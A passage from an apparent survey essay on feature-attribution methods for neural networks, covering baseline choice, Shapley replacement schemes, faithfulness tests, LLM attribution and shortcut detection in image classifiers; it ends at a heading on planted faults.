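In the game for gradients, play starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue, and the best strategy is to continue only if the neuron is active. Play then moves to a randomly chosen neuron in the next layer back, with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Many rounds give a probability distribution over paths through the network. The gradient for an input feature is the weighted frequency with which paths reach it on the first player's turn, minus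 the same frequency for the opponent. In a second version, the players choose the route themselves, favouring larger contributions, and their visits to the inputs give the alpha-beta rules of LRP.

At (2, 1), both forms of the example network have gradient (0, 0), but for different reasons, which a heatmap of the gradient does not show. In 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the hidden unit is inactive and blocks the backward signal before it reaches the inputs. In ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), both hidden units are active, and their contributions to each input's gradient have opposite signs and cancel.

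To compare two networks of the same architecture, the paper uses the Hellinger distance between their path distributions Π_A and Π_B:

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A(path) × Π_B(path)))

The sum runs over all paths, but one backward pass can compute it. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no path. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel. Network A uses them 90% and 10% of the time, and network B uses them 10% and 90%. The pixel gets the same total in both networks, but H is √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63.

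When the researchers randomised trained networks from the output backwards, H rose sharply at the first randomised layer and then stayed close to its value for fully random networks, but the heatmaps kept much of their structure. In the vision transformer, the alpha-beta map for the fully randomised network had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, ignoring signs, which was the highest of any method tested. Across images, H was almost unrelated to how similar the heatmaps looked. The backward calculation therefore depends on the learned weights, but adding up the paths into a map loses that dependence. The researchers don't present this as a defence of the heatmaps and write that "the map-level failure stands".

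A large H shows that the calculations differ, but not that the trained network's calculation is meaningful. Even two networks with unrelated random weights are nearly as far apart as the measure allows, excluding paths that stop early. In a more informative preliminary result, at least one version of the game distinguished pairs of images from the same class from pairs from different classes on every architecture tested.

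## What should stand in for a missing feature?

Removal tests and leave-one-out scores treat a masked word as absent. But most networks can't run without a value for every feature, so masking one means putting another value in its place.

Nearly every method requires a choice of what stands in for a missing feature. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, while LIME and KernelSHAP replace the masked features before each query. LRP has no such setting, but its rules imply a choice. It divides the whole score, which amounts to comparing the input with a case where the score is zero. In deep Taylor decomposition, each rule corresponds to a different root point. The plain gradient needs no stand-in because it compares the input only with inputs right next to it.

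### Choosing a baseline

For the example network at (2, 1), Integrated Gradients gave (2/3, 1/3) from the baseline (0, 0). From (1, 0), the straight line to the input consists of the points (1 + α, α). Their sum, 1 + 2α, never falls below 1, so the output is flat all the way and both attributions are zero. Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Where the output rises | Integrated Gradients at (2, 1) |
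|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | First third of the line | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | First fifth of the line | (0.3, 0.2) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Nowhere | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | First third of the line | (1, 0) |

Each row correctly explains the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for that row's baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked.

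The simplest answer is a fixed baseline, usually all zeros, at which the network's output is neutral. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of networks that detect patterns in molecules, justifies its zero baseline on the grounds that every network predicts no pattern when given only zeros. This check is sensible but doesn't settle the choice, because baselines that pass it can give different attributions, as (0, 0) and (−1, 1) do in the table, where the output is 0 at both. In the last row, x2 gets no attribution because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. For the same reason, a black ball gets no attribution when the baseline is black.

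Zeros are also not always neutral. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains networks that detect tumours in tissue slides, using vectors that represent small patches of each slide as inputs. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning there, and the dataset average favours the more common class. For a slide with a tumour, the paper therefore takes its baseline from tumour-free slides. The attributions then show what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know.

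*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a test that removes and restores pixels. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph (higher is better). This doesn't prove that blurring is best, because the test also has to fill in the pixels it removes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of fill can change which method scores best, even for linear models.

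One can also avoid relying on a single baseline. Expected Gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes among several such approaches, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines x′, usually drawn from the data:

EG_i(x) = E_x′ [ IG_i(x; x′) ]

If half the baselines were (0, 0) and half (1, 0), the example would give (1/3, 1/6). These sum to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output at the baselines. The result now depends on the choice of dataset rather than on a single baseline. Averaging explanations over many baselines also differs from using the average input as the baseline. The average input may be a state that never occurs, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns can be a problem.

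### Marginal and conditional replacement

Methods that mask some features and keep others raise a further question: should the replacement values fit the features that remain? Suppose a table lists each person's age and year of birth, and we mask only the year of birth. Marginal replacement draws a year from the whole dataset, so it can produce a seventy-year-old born in 2010. Conditional replacement draws only from people of the same age. If S is the group of features kept, the two choices define the output v(S) as

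marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

When features are independent, the two are the same. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far they can diverge otherwise. Let x1 and x2 be features that are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are:

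| Features kept | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ in the third row because conditional replacement takes into account that x1 must be 1 when x2 is 1. The Shapley values are therefore (1/2, 0) with marginal replacement and (1/4, 1/4) with conditional replacement.

Janzing and colleagues consider the second answer wrong because it gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. The Shapley axiom that gives zero credit to features with no effect doesn't rule this out, because it applies to v, and conditional replacement makes v depend on x2 even though f does not.

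Their main argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the corresponding quantities are related in the world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone, which is marginal replacement. They also compared the two choices on linear models, taking the true contribution of a feature to be its weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal replacement came closer, but the comparison is circular because that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

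Software already mostly used marginal replacement. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, which is hard to compute, and approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal replacement. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) warned that the resulting explanations could be very wrong when features are correlated, and extended KernelSHAP to account for the correlations. Janzing and colleagues replied that marginal replacement was the right quantity to compute.

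The argument against marginal replacement is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. A second model, x1 + 10(x1 − x2), gives the same output as the first on all real data, where x1 and x2 are equal, but its marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are (5.5, −5). These values correctly reflect the model's large weights, but someone who cares only about real cases would find them misleading, because the two large effects always cancel there. Conditional replacement gives (1/4, 1/4) for both models.

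Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They illustrate this with two cases:

- A bank refuses a loan, and the applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. For a linear model this is unsurprising, because that ranking is based on how much each such change would affect the score.
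- A biologist wants to know which genes determine the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had passed over.

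In the second case, the model is only a way to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues think most explanations are meant to explain the model itself, and recommend marginal replacement for those. They also found that the biologist can instead keep marginal replacement and fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

Giving credit to unused features can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional replacement also gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model but correlates with features that were. The same calculation could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, although simple correlations might reveal this too. But the attributions also depend on which unused features one includes, and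 adding body mass index lowered the relative importance of the other features.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives a third answer, using knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. In the example with two equal features, if x2 causes x1, then setting x2 also changes x1, and the values are (1/4, 1/4). If x1 causes x2, setting x2 does not change x1, and the values are (1/2, 0). The method distinguishes these two cases, which conditional replacement treats alike, but it requires causal knowledge that people rarely have about pixels or words.

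### Blanked images and broken text

Impossible inputs are a worse problem for images and text, where the usual replacements are black patches and deleted words. A network's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it normally behaves. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. LIME would count such a change as evidence that the irrelevant patches supported the diagnosis.

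They call this missingness bias and measure it by how much masking changes the mix of predicted classes. If p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked inputs, then

bias = Σ_c q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

A classifier that labels half of all complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones has a bias of 0.37.

The proposed remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its class scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete input. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than remedies that need more computation, though retraining the network on masked inputs worked best for the brain scans. More realistic replacement values gave inconsistent results. On two of the tabular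 datasets, using the model's built-in handling of missing values increased the bias.

MCal takes little compute, but the resulting explanation describes the network together with its correction, not the network alone. MCal is also fitted to give the original label even when the mask hides the tumour itself, so some of the change in output that it removes may be a proper response to missing evidence.

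### Filling the gaps with a language model

Another approach is to make the altered inputs look natural. LIME turns "The movie was bad" into fragments such as "movie bad", which a classifier trained on ordinary sentences has rarely seen. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to fill the gaps. For each mask, the model writes one text that leaves the unmasked words unchanged. Half of the 20 texts should keep the classifier's label and half should change it. For the second half, the method preferentially masks words that probably matter, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms. The method then fits a linear surrogate as in LIME, weighting each text by its similarity to the original in both words and meaning.

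They tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets: film-review sentiment (SST-2), toxic posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People had marked the words that justified each label. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score 0.5. PR-AUC depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are marked.

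| Method | ROC-AUC, SST-2 | ROC-AUC, HateXplain | ROC-AUC, CoLA | PR-AUC, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 | 0.366 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.455 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.483 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 | 0.425 |

LIME-LLM had the best ROC-AUC on all three datasets without access to the classifier's weights, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is small, and its PR-AUC there is lower. The result also depends on which language model fills the gaps. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with GPT-4.1 the ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell to 0.578. LIME's scores on HateXplain and CoLA are strange, because unreliable outputs alone should give about 0.5. Reversing its ranking on CoLA would give 0.745, which is higher than any method's score in the table.

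More importantly, the test measures plausibility. It shows that LIME-LLM picks out the words people consider important, but not that the classifier used them. The method may favour such words by design, because the language model is given the intended label and tends to change the words a human reader would change.

The method needs a moderate amount of computation for short texts. Explaining all 150 took 150 calls to Claude and just under an hour. An earlier method that let a language model paraphrase freely needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours, and scored only 0.439 on SST-2. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the low score to paraphrases that change wording, grammar and tone together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one word.

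### Training a network on masked inputs

Another option is to include inputs with missing features in the training data, so that the model has already seen the kind of query the explanation method makes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. During training, they replaced a random share of the tokens with a special mask token and had the model predict the originals. The model therefore learned to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", and they use that token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. A standard language model has no such baseline, because it never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

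This makes it fair to query the model with whole tokens masked, but it is less clear that it makes Integrated Gradients fair. In training, each position held either a token or the mask, never a blend of the two, so the model was trained only on the ends of the path from mask to token. Madsen and colleagues, however, describe the whole path as consisting of states the model was trained on. Masking each token in turn and measuring the change in output would avoid this problem, but it would take one query per token.

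Training on masks also changes the argument about correlated features. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and a network learns to predict a target equal to x1 while each feature is masked at random. When x1 is masked, the best prediction is x2. The trained network's outputs then match the conditional column of the earlier table, and both features get 1/4. The answer is now true to the model as well as to the data, because the network uses x2 when x1 is missing.

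This approach requires a new model, because applying it to an existing network changes that network, so the method is no longer post hoc. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Masking may not be the cause of the gap, since Steerling-8B also had less training and has to route its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts. Models trained this way are also usually slower to run, because they can't reuse earlier computation as standard language models do. Madsen and colleagues recovered much of that speed by having the model write in blocks and storing the computation for each finished block.

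Fine-tuning an existing network on masked inputs takes far less computation than training a new one, and it worked better on the brain scans than the other retraining methods. But it still produces a different network, whose explanations may not hold for the original.

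## Can an explanation predict what the network will do?

At (2, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns 2/3 to the example network's first input and 1/3 to its second, although a small change to either input would leave the output at 1. Still, people often read attributions as predictions of how the output would respond to a change. A loan applicant wants to know whether a better credit score would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

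*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attributions can't be relied on to predict what a network will do, no matter how one interprets them.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness. The other is a form of linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were explained alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For such a sum, the two properties fix every attribution at the value of the feature's function at the input minus its value at the baseline. (If there are many baselines, it is minus the average value.)

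Functions of a single feature are therefore enough to show the problem. Take the input x = 2 and the baseline 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Integrated Gradients at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Functions A and B have the same attribution, but A rises near the input and B falls. Function C equals A for every x above 1, yet its attribution is 0. So a positive attribution doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect on the output.

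The theorem follows from pairs like A and B. Suppose someone sees the attribution 1 and has to decide whether the function is rising or falling near the input. They may use any rule they like, including a random one. Let p be the probability that they answer "falling". They are then right about A with probability 1 − p and right about B with probability p. Statisticians call the worst success rates over all rising and all falling functions the specificity and the sensitivity, so

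specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which uses no information about the network, also reaches 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the inequality for any two behaviours within a chosen distance of the input, not only rising and falling.

These results require two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, as a black image does, or a training set with one distant example. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to extend either behaviour beyond the neighbourhood with a few linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and for linear models an attribution does reveal the slope.

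This conclusion is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, because the failure occurs around the input itself and not just in some other neighbourhood.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a rule has only two, applied or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule that helps in some combinations of rules and harms in others can have a Shapley value of zero.

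### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem's worst case requires function B to overshoot and come back down, which trained networks might seldom do. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived functions. The first is another calculation, for the simple functions a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the attribution at x = 1 and the slope differ in sign in 25% to 50% of cases.

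In the experiments, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (wines, credit applications, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three of them collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. From these measurements, they determined whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both results by checking whether the feature's attribution, or the size of that attribution, exceeded a threshold.

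SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel. When the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes stayed the same.

Some of the failure probably comes from how the attributions were interpreted. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a feature's value and its baseline. When the baseline is the average example, a feature with a below-average value therefore gets a negative attribution even if raising it would raise the output. This happens even in a linear model, and SHAP has the same problem. Dividing by the difference would remove it. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum,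 where the difference is never negative. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using an attribution's sign to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, as people do, but weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For small enough changes to the input, it correctly predicts how the output will change, because that is what a derivative measures. How small the changes must be depends on the network and can't be determined from the gradient.

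For larger changes, one can ask the network directly. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, as opposed to not changing it at all. If the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, it can't reach ε without also differing from its original value at nearby points. Random queries will sooner or later land on such a point. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

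1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten watermark pixels. Direct querying is therefore practical for a question about a few features, but not for a search through thousands of them.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* takes a similar approach to prompts. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) define a token's score as the answer to one exact question, which is how much more probable the response is when the model knows the token than when it doesn't:

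score = log [ P(response | whole prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how probable the model itself considers each one there. This is conditional replacement, with the language model supplying the distribution. The score requires only output probabilities, and it is clear to a reader what it predicts. It does not predict anything else, such as what would happen if two tokens changed together.

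### Deletion and insertion

Researchers mostly use deletion tests to compare methods on trained networks. They remove the features in order of attribution, highest first, and record the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

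In the example network at (0.3, 0.2), removing x1 first gives the outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, while removing x2 first gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The test correctly favours attributions that rank x1 higher. At (2, 1), both orders give 1, 1 and 0, so the test can't distinguish (2/3, 1/3) from (1/2, 1/2), or even from (5, −4). At any input, attributions with the same ranking also get the same score, whatever their sizes.

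A method can score well for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The model's output may fall only because the altered inputs are unnatural. A method that removes features in the same way as the test also has an advantage. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss this advantage for Value Zeroing, which sets a token's representation to zero and measures the effect. They would expect it to be the theoretical best in a test of how far the model's probability changes. They instead counted how often the predicted label flipped, which should weaken the advantage, but Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion score for Llama-3.1-8B.

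Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results. For the same model on film reviews, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than a random ranking at deletion (0.169 against 0.177, where higher is better in their version), but clearly better at insertion (0.128 against 0.172, where lower is better). This makes sense if a review expresses the same opinion several times, because restoring a few of the words that express it is enough to recover the label, but removing them leaves plenty of others.

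### Retraining, and tasks with known answers

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to fix the problem of unnatural inputs by retraining. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. The new network was trained on images with the same kind of blanks, so a loss of accuracy means the removed pixels carried information about the label.

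After retraining, the test no longer examines the network whose explanations are in question. If two features are always equal and the original network uses only x1, a faithful method ranks x1 first. A network retrained without x1 uses x2 instead and loses no accuracy, so the faithful ranking looks worthless. Retraining measures which features contain information that the others lack, which is a property of the data.

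Synthetic tasks seem to make explanations easier to check, because the researcher decides which features matter. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such tasks to test LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*. In one, the correct output was x1·sin(x2), and a third feature, x3, was pure noise during training but followed the output at test time. In another, they trained a network to classify shapes and then added a bright pixel to the corner of the test images from one class. They reasoned that the networks couldn't have learned to use x3 or the pixel, so an explanation that highlighted either had to be wrong. Several methods did highlight the pixel.

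However, a network that has never seen a bright corner pixel may still react to one. Integrated Gradients and occlusion give exactly zero to an input that never affects the output, so if either highlights the pixel, the network is responding to it and the explanation is correct. The task's designer knows which features ought to matter, but not necessarily which ones the network uses. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing LIME on classifiers that were built to use only ten words of a review.

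### Equalising how much each method keeps

Language models brought a gentler kind of removal test, in which nobody has to choose a cut-off. It scales each attribution to a score s between 0 and 1 and keeps the word with probability s. If D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the removal, and D₀ is the distance when every word is gone, then

keeping score = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

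A companion test removes each word with probability s, and its score is D / D₀. Higher is better in both.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on the keeping test simply by giving everything a high score, since the model then sees more of the text. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews show this. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original keeping score |
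|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table. The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that they average a set value π:

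(s_1^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The first keeps two words on average and the second keeps 1.2. Each score in the second list is the square of the matching score in the first, and the lists become identical once both are adjusted to have the same average, π. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

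On the film reviews, random scores fall from second place to last in the rankings, Value Zeroing rises from last to near the top, and Grad-ELLM loses first place. Random scores should have the lowest average keeping score, and across five datasets they do for both Llama and Mistral.

The removal scores are less reassuring, because even after the correction, random scores beat at least two established methods on average for each model. Grad-ELLM has the highest average for both models, but for one its lead comes entirely from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the scores are above 1.5 and dominate the average. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset based on its score on these same tests. In the example curves they discuss, most methods beat random scores only when the model keeps more than half of the words. The correction removes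 one unfair advantage, but the test still zeroes out words and doesn't establish which method is best.

### Reasoning that passes through generated text

When a language model's answer depends mostly on its own earlier sentences, attributing the answer directly to the prompt misses whatever shaped them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces the influence back through those earlier sentences.

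They apply an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, counting the prompt and all earlier generated sentences as features. They set negative attributions to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which each row contains the shares of one sentence's sources. To get the total influence, they add up the routes of every length:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

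Suppose a prompt gives a number of apples in one sentence and their price in another. The model first writes an intermediate sentence that draws equally on both, then an answer that draws 80% on the intermediate sentence and 20% on the price. Direct attribution to the prompt gives only the 20% for the price. The graph also assigns half of the 80% to each prompt sentence, for a total of 40% for the number and 60% for the price.

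Walker and Ewetz tested this with five attribution methods and four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, arithmetic problems and questions that need several facts. They deleted prompt sentences in order of attribution and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The graph improved the score in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average, and in all 80 comparisons on the other two tasks, by about 11%.

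This is strong evidence that indirect influence matters, but the number of wins makes the result look broader than it is. Every comparison is between a method with the graph and the same method without it, so none shows how the graph compares with a surrogate such as ContextCite. Many comparisons also share the same examples and differ only in which of two related scores they use. Some wins are tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

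Another test used the arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. It measured the percentage of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. Using the graph improved the result in 17 of 20 comparisons, by a large amount for some methods. With sentence removal on the smallest Llama model, for example, the percentage rose from 24% to 42%. Even the best combination reached only 64%. The original sentences matter about equally to the problem, but the test assumes that the model also relied on them about equally, which may not be true.

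Setting negative attributions to zero is also a risk. Walker and Ewetz defend it partly by citing guided back-propagation and LRP, but Sixt and colleagues showed that backward rules with only positive shares can produce explanations that no longer depend on the output they started from. Over a long chain of reasoning, this could make the explanations of different late sentences look alike. Allowing negative values is not an easy alternative, because in Walker and Ewetz's trials it made the totals explode or cancel.

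### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

Most of these tests ask why a model produced its output. When the output is wrong, it can be more useful to ask why the model preferred it to the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, attribute the difference between two scores at the position where the answer first goes wrong:

Δ = score of the wrong token − score of a better token

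They divide Δ among the prompt tokens with AttnLRP. Positive relevance supports the mistake and negative relevance supports the better token. Anything that raises both tokens' scores equally cancels out.

In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was asked to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare without using commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. When the researchers compared the comma with the word "and", they found that the word "commas" in the instruction had almost no influence against the comma, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly counted against a comma. Giving too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools.

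Often there was no suitable pair of tokens to compare. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. Replacing the wrong token with the better one had to put the answer back on a correct path, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. Only 41% of the mathematics failures and 17% to 21% of the failures on the other benchmarks had a suitable pair. For instructions and tool use, the usual obstacle was that no single replacement token could correct the answer.

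The prompt heatmap was uninformative in 23 of the 57 usable cases from the three benchmarks without tools. If the other 34 are typical, it was informative for roughly one in seven of the original failures. Tracing relevance through the hidden layers explained some of the rest, but mathematics remained difficult. In one problem, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and a prompt heatmap can't show where such a calculation went wrong.

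Whether a heatmap "gives a clue" is also a matter of judgement. Two annotators at first agreed on 71% of the instruction cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the programming cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on the programming cases rose to 88%.

A masking test relied less on judgement. For 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-ranked prompt tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which failed in a few cases. So the rankings predict which small changes to the prompt will stop the model from preferring a wrong token. But the test counted a switch to any other token as a success, even if that token was also wrong, and it is hard to judge how good 1.7 is without a random ranking for comparison.

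Tan, Zhang and colleagues also ran larger models on the cases where the smallest one failed to follow instructions. Relevance shifted towards the better token, most clearly where the larger model corrected the mistake, and they take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But much of the shift follows from arithmetic, because AttnLRP approximately divides up Δ. When a larger model prefers the better token, Δ turns negative, and the relevance tends to turn negative too. More informatively, the words that stated the constraint, such as the ban on commas, had no net influence against the mistake in the smallest model but a clear one in the larger models.

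## Do the explanations help people find a network's mistakes?

A classifier can be accurate for a bad reason, such as recognising horses by a copyright mark. Researchers call this a shortcut, and tests on more photographs from the same collection won't reveal it. Attributions have helped people find several shortcuts, though each finding took further experiments to confirm.

### Shortcuts found with heatmaps

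The horse classifier is the best-known case. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared it with a deep neural network on the same collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were accurate. LRP placed the network's relevance on the horse and rider, but placed most of the other classifier's relevance on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. (The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type, based on statistical summaries of image patches.)

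The researchers confirmed the evidence from the heatmaps by editing the photographs. Removing the tag weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also had a fault, which people missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by having a program group similar heatmaps, so that a person only had to inspect the groups. For some aeroplane photographs, the relevance lay on the borders, where the software had padded the picture to make it square. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

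DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to suspect their networks before they drew any heatmaps. They trained the networks in the same way as several published systems, taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all other X-rays from another. On X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Heatmaps from Expected Gradients then suggested possible causes, including the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

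To test the first of these, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds more than swapping the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray also raised its log-odds far more than random patches did.

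DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts, such as how patients were positioned, worked in both of their datasets. A network that uses such shortcuts can stay accurate at a new hospital, so testing its accuracy there isn't enough to rule them out. Attributions may reveal such shortcuts.

### Faults that researchers planted

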